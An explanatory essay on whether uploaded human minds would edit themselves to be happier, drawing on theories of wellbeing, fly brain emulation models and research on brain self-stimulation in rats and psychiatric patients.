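# Would uploaded minds change themselves to enjoy life more?

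## Uploaded minds, moods and the question of choice

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, build a computer model with the same connections, and run the model on a fast machine. The technique is called whole brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about what a society of uploads might look like, shortens "emulation" to "em". The website for his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an em as a robot brain that is still "recognizably human". An upload would start out with the memories, skills, loyalties and temper of the person scanned.

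Nobody has made a human upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. The report does not cover ethics, consciousness or the preservation of personality. Most of the writing on how uploads would feel comes from economists, philosophers and novelists.

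### What software allows

An upload's complete state is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, whereas no instrument can read out the complete state of a living brain or restore an earlier one. Whoever controls the computer can copy those numbers to a second machine and start it, creating a second person with the same past. They can also stop the program, and no time passes for the upload until someone restarts it. If they save the state on Monday night and reload it on Wednesday, the upload wakes with no trace of Tuesday. If they change some of the numbers before the restart, a slightly different mind wakes up.

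Oesterheld points out in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that an upload would think faster on a faster computer and could travel over the internet, and that programmers could presumably simulate the taste of food and many other bodily sensations. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, by Sotala, lists changing its own motivational system among the ways a digital mind could improve itself, along with better algorithms and new mental modules.

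People already adjust their moods with coffee, alcohol, therapy and antidepressants. But a drug reaches the whole brain through the blood and acts on many kinds of cell at once, and the patient can't return to the exact brain they had before. A mood edit, meaning any deliberate change to an upload's software that alters how the upload feels, could in principle be narrower, and a saved copy would make it reversible. The upload could also test the edit on a copy of itself, let the copy live through a month on fast hardware, and hear its account before deciding. The essay *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* describes something similar, in which temporary, sped-up copies study questions such as "What do I want in life?" and report back to the original.

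Such a trial has a weakness that more computing power would not fix, because the copy judges the edit with an edited mind. A change that makes the copy more contented with everything will probably make it more contented with the change too. The copy may also like its new life and object to being switched off when the month is over.

In humans, mood depends partly on circumstances (health, money, company) and partly on baseline mood, the level a person tends to return to after good or bad events. If an upload could reset its own baseline, its mood would no longer depend mainly on its circumstances. A LessWrong post titled *Utilitarianism- WBE (uploading) > FAI* (the abbreviations stand for whole brain emulation and friendly artificial intelligence) suggests that emulation could end all suffering, through virtual reality or through "digital alteration of your source code". In *Deep Utopia*,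 the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and the announcement *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* adds the premise that "human nature becomes entirely malleable" once technology is mature. Hanson's forecast, as Oesterheld reports it, is more modest. He predicts that ems (emulated minds) will probably not suffer much, because they or others can so easily control their virtual surroundings and even their brains. Oesterheld has reservations about Hanson's predictions on the values of ems, partly because he expects more regulation than Hanson does.

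We assume here that uploads are conscious, because otherwise a mood edit would change only how a program behaves, and nobody would feel better. Philosophers disagree about whether uploads would be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of.

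### Pleasure, desire and the deleted boredom

A mood edit most directly changes hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is to the one who has it. The term covers much more than ecstasy and agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists contentment, relief and tranquillity as pleasures, and boredom, grief, shame and dread as displeasures.

Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and their disagreement affects how much of an uploaded mind an edit would have to change. Phenomenalists think pleasure is a certain feel or tone. If they are right, an engineer might in principle increase it and leave the rest of the mind as it was. Intentionalists, such as the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, think pleasure has an object, such as a friend's success. On their view, an engineer could not increase pleasure on its own. The edit would have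 to make the upload take pleasure in something, and what a person takes pleasure in is a good part of who that person is.

Higher hedonic tone also does not necessarily mean higher wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. There are three main theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whatever she feels about it. Objective list theorists hold that several things, typically knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, are good for a person even if she does not want them.

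An upload who checks insurance contracts for a living and finds the work dull might delete her capacity for boredom. The ten-thousandth contract would then bother her no more than the first, and she would stop looking for anything else to do.

A hedonist would at first welcome the edit because it removes a displeasure. It doesn't matter that the contracts are trivial, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least the simple forms of hedonism hold that pleasure is good whenever someone has it, even when its object is worthless. But the hedonist may still have doubts, because a pain that is bad in itself can be useful. A dog bite is useful if it teaches the victim to keep away from the dog, and boredom might have driven this upload towards work or company that she would have enjoyed far more. The hedonist would therefore have to weigh the edit's overall effect on pleasure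 and displeasure, and nothing else.

A desire theorist would judge the edit by what the upload wanted. She wanted to be rid of her boredom, and she is. But suppose she also wanted to write a history of her home town, and boredom with contracts used to send her back to the manuscript in the evenings. She hasn't touched it since the edit. If she still wants to finish it, the edit has set back one of her desires. If that desire has faded along with the boredom, the theorist must decide whether her earlier desires still count. If only present desires matter, an upload could do very well by editing itself to want very little. If past desires matter too, the edit has harmed her, though she would deny it.

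A list theorist counts the relief as a benefit of the edit but also considers other goods. The contracts are as boring as before, though the upload no longer notices. After years of contentedly checking them, she has less knowledge, fewer friends and no book. A list theorist can call that a worse life even if she is cheerful throughout and wants nothing different. A hedonist would count those losses only to the extent that they reduced her pleasure.

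Adherents of all three theories can approve of an upload lifting itself out of a deep depression if it keeps its friendships, projects and curiosity. The hard cases are edits that work by changing what the upload notices or cares about.

### The exchange of May 2014

In May 2014, commenters on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in future technology, argued about Hanson's forecast that cheap copying would multiply ems until most of them earned a subsistence wage, just enough to pay for the computing power and upkeep an upload needs to keep running. One commenter doubted that an average year of such a life would be worth more than zero quality-adjusted life years, the unit health economists use to weight length of life by its quality. After some debate over whether an em's wish to live would show that its life was good, another participant said that ems "should have some ability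 to alter themselves to enjoy life more" and asked, "Wouldn't they use that?"

One answer was selection. The kinds of upload that are copied most come to dominate the population, so if enjoying life made ems even slightly less productive, the alteration would not become common. Another commenter doubted that ems could be altered this way at all, since the premise is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding its "spaghetti code". Another possibility raised was that most ems would be slaves whose owners decided about copying. Those owners might also decide about moods.

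One reply was that making miserable workers a bit happier does not seem to make them less productive today, so there seems no reason ems should lack similar options. In response to the point about spaghetti code, one participant expected "faster and more reliable evaluations of Prozac-like interventions" (Prozac is an antidepressant). The same participant also guessed that emotions about running short of computing time would be less deeply ingrained than those about running short of food.

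The point about Prozac is stronger than its one line suggests, because edits to uploads would be easier to test than drugs. Doctors testing an antidepressant give some patients the drug and others a placebo. Because patients differ, the doctors need many of them, and weeks of waiting, to tell the drug's effect from ordinary variation. An experimenter with uploads could start two copies from the same saved state, edit one, and compare them. Any lasting difference would come from the edit or from chance events after the start, and repeated runs would separate the two. None of this requires understanding the code. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compares the brain to "spaghetti object code" to argue that it would be very hard to abstract a generic brain from it. Finding one adjustment that helps is a much easier task.

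Better testing is a weaker answer to the other two replies. It could find an edit that lifts mood without reducing output, and selection would then not work against that edit, but nobody in the exchange could establish whether such an edit exists. Testing also doesn't protect the upload from an owner, who could run the same trials to find the mood that suits the owner best.

### Four questions in one

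"Wouldn't they use that?" sounds like a single question, but a yes or no to it depends on several separate matters.

Whether mood edits could raise wellbeing depends partly on whether hedonic tone can rise and stay up without damaging memory, judgement or the ability to avoid harm. People with unusual genes, and people who have had electrodes in their brains, can supply some evidence about this. The answer also depends partly on values, as the example of deleting boredom shows, and no experiment will settle that part.

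*Would uploads want them?* Uploads would begin with human motives, so some would presumably refuse an edit that took away something they valued more than feeling good. All of them would readily accept if psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and displeasure motivate us, were true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt it. A soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades, and a dying woman fights to stay alive although she knows that mostly pain remains. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1729 that people desire esteem, love and knowledge, none of which is the same as their own pleasure. Hedonists can always reply that the soldier wanted a last moment of heroic satisfaction, but we have no reason to believe this explanation just because it is possible.

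An upload can lose the choice of whether to change itself because someone else makes it, or it can choose freely and then see others copied in its place. Neither has to involve misery. In *Anissimov On Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists changes that many people would see as drawbacks of a world of ems. One is that ems' minds might change to take more happiness from work and to accept more inequality and workplace domination. Such a change would make ems enjoy life more and help them compete, but it might benefit an employer more than the em. Editing might not even be necessary. Matt Cederholm, a reader commenting at Econlib (2016), asked why the first ems would not simply be copies of people who "actually enjoy servitude". However, *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, notes that it is not obvious whether emulations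 would be happy working all the time.

Because uploaded minds can be copied, total welfare depends on more than the sum of individual decisions. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an em that learns a job and is then copied a million times. An edit made just before the copying would improve a million lives, or spoil them if it was botched. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not satisfy, and they examine minds that might have stronger claims to resources than any human has. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also warn against applying current human norms to such minds without adjustment. A population whose owners had set every mood to contentment could have very high total pleasure even though none of its members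 had chosen how to feel.

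## The emulated fly brain: copying a brain without understanding it

In 2025 the largest brain with a complete and checked wiring map was the fruit fly's. An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human's has tens of billions. Neuroscientists have used the fly's map, called a connectome, to build a running model of the whole brain. Although nobody claims that the model has moods, it is useful here because its makers copied a brain they did not fully understand, and because they left out the parts a mood edit would need.

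### From slices to a running model

To make a connectome, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the corrections took 33 person-years for the map of a female fly's brain, which has more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another.

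The map shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but it contains no activity. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) added activity with a simple rule. Each of their 127,400 simulated neurons has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, depending on whether its chemical messenger excites or inhibits them. The more synapses between two neurons, the bigger the change. The voltage then leaks back towards rest, but if it reaches −45 millivolts, the receiving neuron fires, resets, and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. One synapse contributes at most about a quarter of a millivolt, so a neuron fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

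Every neuron follows the same equations with the same constants. The team took all but one of the constants from earlier work and adjusted the last, the strength of a single synapse, to fit what biologists already knew about feeding.

They then switched on chosen sensory neurons, starting with those that taste sugar. This led to firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. It happened in every run with the real wiring, but in one run out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which biologists had thought signaled attractive tastes, would suppress feeding, and live flies did hold back from feeding when the researchers activated those neurons with light. In a second circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch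 sensors would strongly activate a key neuron and that another group would not, although both connect to it.

Of the 164 predictions that the team could check against real flies, 91% were correct. That figure includes a screen of 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on MN9. Without the screen, it falls to 84%. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the accuracy as 95%, which matches the result for the screen alone (101 of 106 correct).

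### The missing chemistry

The simulated fly is never hungry or full. A live fly extends its proboscis towards sugar when it is hungry, whereas the model responds to the same sugar signal in much the same way every time. Shiu and colleagues say they left out internal state and long-range neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that carry signals beyond the synapse. Neuropeptides, dopamine and serotonin are all neuromodulators, which change how other neurons respond. The model contains the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin, but the researchers treated them as simply excitatory.

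This omission probably explains one of the model's failures. A cell type called Usnea has a strong effect on feeding in live flies and almost none in the simulation. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent.

Human mood seems more like a fly's hunger than like its sugar reflex, because it lasts for hours or weeks and changes how a person responds to the same event. Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome alone would not capture mood. Drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering a single connection, and antidepressants that work through serotonin also act on brain chemistry. One person could therefore have the same connectome on a good day and a terrible one. Mandelbaum warns that a faithful copy might need biochemical detail, perhaps down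 to individual molecules, and that copying at that level may be unfeasible for a very long time.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. Their minimum standard includes both connections that grow and disappear with experience and several interacting systems of neuromodulators. The fly model has neither. Neuromodulators are also hard to measure. Biologists can track dopamine and serotonin in a living fly with fluorescent sensors, but they have few tools for tracking neuropeptides, for which a fly has about 50 genes.

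### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. According to Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. Eon's engineers joined the model by Shiu and colleagues to published models of the fly's visual pathway and body. Every 15 milliseconds, their program passed taste and touch signals from the body to the brain, and passed commands back from a handful of output neurons, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The engineers set by hand how strongly each command affected turning or speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. What the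 simulated fly saw had little influence on what it did. Eon describes internal state, learning and hormonal changes as "largely missing".

Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded by showing how little a walking fly proves. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body. They trained another network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. The team had not tried a random network, and one reviewer asked them to. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have exploited something real in the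 worm's wiring.

It isn't clear how closely the worm experiment resembles what Eon did. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, but Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Eon released no paper or code with its announcement, so outsiders couldn't check. Either way, the walking is poor evidence for the brain model. The feeding response is better evidence, because it almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

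Another wave of demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*), and hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies".

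Copying a human brain is much further off. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### No dial marked happiness

Even if engineers eventually made a human upload, with chemistry good enough for it to feel and act like the original person, they might not know how to make it happier. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy, explains why by comparing uploading to porting, which is moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, provided she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers would need to know how each small part of a brain responds to its inputs and how the parts connect, but not why this brain loves jazz or dreads Mondays.

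None of the numbers in the finished upload would be labelled "happiness". Changing one at random would probably do nothing, and changing thousands would probably do damage. This is the opacity objection behind the "spaghetti code" remark of 2014.

The fly researchers faced a small version of the problem. They had the wiring and could inspect every voltage, but they couldn't read off which neurons mattered for feeding. They took the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar and silenced them one at a time, rerunning the model each time to see what happened to MN9. They also stimulated each neuron on its own and found 47 that could make MN9 fire. Of these, 14 were also needed for the normal response to sugar.

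Someone looking for a way to edit mood could use the same method, but would start with less knowledge. The fly researchers knew which neurons respond to sugar, and they had an output they could count. Nobody knows of a single neuron whose firing rate measures how happy a person is.

On the other hand, people already change moods with tools they understand poorly. Many antidepressants slow the reabsorption of serotonin, so that more of it stays between neurons. Psychiatrists prescribe them without being able to trace the path from serotonin to a better mood. An engineer could imitate such a drug by lowering one number, the rate at which the upload's simulated synapses clear serotonin. She could imitate an electrode by adding a small voltage to a chosen patch of neurons, which is roughly what the fly researchers did when they switched on the sugar neurons. (Surgeons have put real electrodes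 in patients' brains, sometimes with striking effects on mood.)

Mandelbaum's argument about chemistry also supports this reply. If a wiring map without serotonin would not reproduce a person's moods, then an upload that does have the person's moods must contain something that does serotonin's job. Its makers would have had to put it there, so they would know where to find it. They might not know what changing it would do, but they could find out by trying.

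Hanson wrote in 1994 that experimenters could combine crude changes, such as the equivalent of drugs, with the ability to "rerun experiments from identical starting points". He was describing how the values of uploads might change under economic pressure, not how to make uploads happier, and the crude changes he listed included torture. He did not advocate such experiments, but he expected someone to carry them out if they worked.

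### A trial on restored copies

Imagine that an uploaded translator called Ines, who usually rates her evenings at about six out of ten, wants to know whether clearing serotonin 5% more slowly would improve her mood. She saves her state, and an experimenter starts some copies from it unchanged and others with the slower clearance. Each copy lives through a month and rates its mood every evening. The experimenter then compares the average rating in the two groups.

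How many copies does the trial need? That depends on how small an improvement Ines cares about and how much the ratings vary for other reasons. Say she wants to detect a gain of 0.2 points. The usual standards are 80% power, which means that a real gain of that size would show up in four trials out of five, and 5% significance, which means that a useless edit would appear to make a difference in only one trial out of 20. The number needed in each group is then

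n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 0.2² ≈ 16 × variance / 0.04

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the monthly averages are.

Results vary widely in a trial on different people. If the standard deviation is 2, the variance is 4 and each group needs 1,600 people. Copies of Ines all share one temperament. If that lowers the standard deviation to 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and each group needs 100 runs, a sixteenth as many.

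Both standard deviations are invented, and the comparison is a little unfair to human trials. Doctors can give each volunteer the drug for one month and a placebo for another, which also removes much of the difference between people. But the first month's treatment may still affect the volunteer in the second month, whereas a restored copy of Ines has never had any treatment.

Each copy needs its own weather, phone calls and small disturbances in its neurons. If the experimenter gave every copy the same month and the same random numbers, all the unchanged copies would live identical lives, and 100 of them would provide no more information than one. With these differences, the trial covers 100 months that Ines might have had, but it provides very little evidence about whether the edit would help her brother.

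The trial would take about seven hours on computers that run a mind 100 times faster than a brain, with one machine for each copy. Between them, the copies would live through 200 months, or nearly 17 years. Ines may not guess right the first time. If she tried 50 edits against one shared control group, the copies would live through 5,100 months, or 425 years. Even if all 50 edits were useless, about one would look like an improvement by chance, so she would have to retest any that seemed to work.

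Clinicians already hope to use brain emulations for something like this. Zanichelli and colleagues mention faster testing of psychiatric treatments as one motive for the field.

### What Ines would still not know

The trial measures ratings, and an edit could change the ratings without changing the feeling. It might make a copy more agreeable, or less inclined to use the low end of the scale. To check for this, the experimenter could also ask each copy to rate the Saturday before the trial, which they all remember and which came before any edit. If the edited copies rate that Saturday 0.2 points higher too, perhaps only their use of the scale has changed. But happier people may also remember the past more fondly, so the check isn't conclusive. Measuring brain activity wouldn't be conclusive either, because researchers learn which activity goes with happiness largely by asking people how they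 feel.

A month-long trial may also be too short. The simulated brain could adapt to the extra serotonin until the benefit disappeared, or a problem could take years to appear. Longer runs would help, but test copies would have to live through more years. Hanson raised the possibility that uploads would go mad in some unknown way after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and no practical trial would show whether an edit made that more likely.

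Rare disasters are also hard to catch. If none of the 100 edited copies has a breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%. Ines might accept that risk for herself, but if an employer then made a million copies of her with the edit, about 30,000 of them could break down.

If an edit makes a test copy miserable, someone is miserable for as long as the run lasts. Restoring the saved state erases all memory of the run and leaves no witness, but the copy still lived through it. Hanson noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving any direct physical evidence.

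Ines can agree to the trial before the experimenter copies her, and every copy will remember agreeing. But volunteers in medical trials may withdraw, and a copy in despair might want to. The experimenter could remove the edit and let that copy go on living, but somebody would have to pay for its computing power. The experimenter could instead delete it, and Hanson expected uploads to disagree about whether that would be death or not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

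A careful experimenter would begin with hour-long runs and very small changes, and would stop any copy whose rating fell below three. These precautions protect the copies only if the ratings reflect how the copies feel. An edit that removed a copy's ability to complain but not its distress would pass all of these checks.

Mineault mentions a Reddit user who feared that the September demonstrations of simulated flies amounted to torture, and he answers that virtual fly brains are not conscious. It would be harder to say this of a human brain model with working mood chemistry, and engineers would have to run many faulty models before they got the chemistry right. Hanson expected that models that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The person scanned could have agreed to this in advance but could not have known what it would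 be like.

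## Animals and patients who controlled stimulation of their own brains

Ines's trial is imaginary, but since the 1950s laboratory animals and a handful of patients have controlled electrodes in their own brains. Futurists call this wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of obtaining what normally triggers it, such as food or company. These animals and patients have come as close as anyone to adjusting their own feelings directly, although an electrode is much cruder than a mood edit could be, because it excites neurons of every kind near its tip.

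### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner, of McGill University in Montreal, were studying how the brain controls sleep when they noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in its cage where it had received an electric current. They then let rats switch on the current themselves, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

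Each of Olds and Milner's 15 rats had an electrode in one part of its brain and a lever that turned on the current. The lever worked for three hours a day and did nothing for another half hour. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the share of 30-second intervals in which each rat pressed the lever. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed it in 75 to 92% of the intervals when it worked and in 6 to 21% when it didn't. Two others had electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing. They never pressed the lever when it worked, but did so in 21 to 31% of the intervals when it didn't, so they probably disliked the current.

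*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports results from later rats. A rat would step on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even if pressing it had no effect, and about five times an hour or less after that. If the electrode was in a rewarding place, the rat pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times if it was in one part of the midbrain. One rat had its electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger and other drives. It pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate.

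To test whether these rats were only stuck in a repetitive habit in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. Their average time on the first run of each day, before any stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth, so they evidently remembered the reward and hurried to it. In another test, the rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. They put up with more pain for stimulation than other rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food. HedWeb's *James Olds* includes his own account of a hungry rat that stopped for stimulation on its way to food and never went on to eat.

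Animals did not always press such a pedal as often as they could. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for only an hour a day. When it had the pedal all day, it still pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours, as if it had had enough. Olds saw no such satiation in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

In an early experiment, he also tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. The rats sought stimulation at 36 of the points, avoided it at 11, and seemed indifferent to it at the other 29. This weakens the objection that engineers could not find a mood control in a brain they did not understand. If an uploaded brain were like a rat's in this respect, stimulating three random points would give about an 85% chance of finding at least one that the upload would work to have stimulated again, though the upload might not enjoy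 it.

### Wanting without liking

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that rewards felt good because they released dopamine in certain pathways, and that animals wanted rewards because they liked them. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he shared this view until his own experiments with rats changed his mind.

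Berridge judged how much rats liked a taste by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts that he and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to make sweet tastes less pleasant. The rats licked their lips as before. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions central to motivation. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when the researchers put it in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so their expressions were not just a fixed reflex.

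When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued or ate more food but showed no sign of liking it more. Berridge called the dopamine effect "wanting", the drive to seek something, as distinct from "liking", the pleasure of having it. He uses the quotation marks because he thinks either can occur without the animal being aware of it.

Studies of people, who can report their feelings, give one reason to treat lip-licking as better evidence of pleasure than lever-pressing, though both are only behaviour. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Drugs that suppress dopamine likewise reduce how much volunteers want a reward, but not how much they like it.

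People can seek a drug without enjoying it. In one study, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure or measurable change in the heart. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

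In the LessWrong exchange of May 2014, one participant relied on a recollection of experiments in which animals sought a stimulus that appeared unpleasant. Psychologists found evidence of something similar in cats in the 1950s. The cats learned which way to turn in a maze to escape stimulation of certain places in the hypothalamus, but they did not learn to turn that way in time to avoid it altogether. One suggested explanation was that the stimulation was rewarding at first but soon became unpleasant. If so, an animal with a button might keep switching on something that it would then want to stop.

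Olds's rats may still have felt pleasure. Their pressing is what we would expect if they wanted the current intensely, but it doesn't show how much they enjoyed the stimulation. An engineer who chose mood edits by counting how many copies asked to keep them could mistake wanting for liking, as early neuroscientists did, and end up with uploads that crave a setting they barely enjoy.

The engineer might do better by targeting liking directly. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of pleasure in the brain, describes small "hedonic hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats. Activating neurons in these hotspots can make a rat show more signs of liking a sweet taste, but activating neurons elsewhere in the same regions can reduce liking or change only wanting. She would therefore have to target the hotspots accurately and would need some measure of pleasure other than demand.

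### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, who chaired psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients and let some of them control the stimulation themselves. In his 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

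One of the two had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator with a button for each of several points in his brain, and a counter that recorded how often he pressed each one. José Delgado, a physiologist who also worked with brain electrodes, describes the case in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, hosted on HedWeb. The man pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and was often impatient and anxious. The counts may not show which button he enjoyed most, because although the septal button gave him some pleasure, he may have pressed it so often because the pleasure always seemed about to become something better.

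Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man whom he called B-19, who had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, wrote that septal stimulation gave him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence. According to a passage quoted on the web page *Robert Heath*, he pressed the stimulation button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when the researchers disconnected him.

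B-19's reports suggest that he enjoyed the stimulation as well as wanting it, although he was in a poor position to speak freely. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. The researchers let him press the button himself only for limited periods, and they used the euphoria to make him respond sexually to women.

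*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives the most detailed account of compulsive use. To treat a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, doctors implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay for signals from the body. She could turn the stimulation up and down with a dial, and soon after the operation she noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. She ran the device continuously at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, according to a quotation from the paper in Gizmodo's *The curious case of a woman addicted to her brain implant*. Like Heath's patient with narcolepsy, she became aroused but did not reach orgasm.

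At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. She kept going despite episodes of a racing heart. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined, but she got better at judging shapes and positions. In the last two years of the account quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, and did almost nothing.

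She seems to have enjoyed the stimulator at first, and she may never have entirely stopped enjoying it. But by the end, her constant use was a sign that something had gone wrong. At times she thought so too, because she begged her family to limit her access to it. Each time, she demanded it back after a short break.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that defends a careful form of wireheading, claims that, unlike with drugs, the pleasure of electrical stimulation does not fade with use and stopping does not make people feel worse. It also claims that people feel compelled to press the button when they are suffering but can leave it alone when they already feel good. The essay gives little evidence for these claims, and Portenoy's patient does not fit them well. Her tampering suggests that the usual strength no longer satisfied her, though her wanting may have grown while her pleasure stayed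 the same. Her anxiety may also have had causes other than the stimulator.

### Asking to be happier

All these people could give themselves another burst of stimulation whenever they held the button or dial. In most modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device sends pulses all day at a strength that doctors choose. The patient cannot keep trying for a better burst and has to ask for a different setting.

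A 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When his doctors had to readjust his stimulator after changing its battery, he asked for a setting that would make him happier. Nautilus discusses the case, which doctors published in 2012 under the title "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and whether the doctors or the patient should decide on the setting.

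His request is the plainest evidence in this literature that some people would use a mood edit if they could. He did not have to be a compulsive user to want one, and he was asking about a state he would live in rather than for another quick burst. Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator even though it had not reduced her symptoms at all. Two patients cannot tell us how common such wishes are, and both had lived with a serious illness. (Surveys have put hypothetical versions of the choice to healthy people.)

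The paper on the 33-year-old considered whether doctors could ever properly use stimulation to make healthy people happier. It found no convincing objection in principle, but it accepted three practical ones: little evidence of benefit, a risk of severe harm, and high cost. The lack of evidence and the cost would matter less to uploads, because they could test an edit on copies and would not need surgery, but the risk of harm would remain. In patients, a small change of setting can turn a good mood into mania, in which people may feel wonderful while making ruinous decisions.

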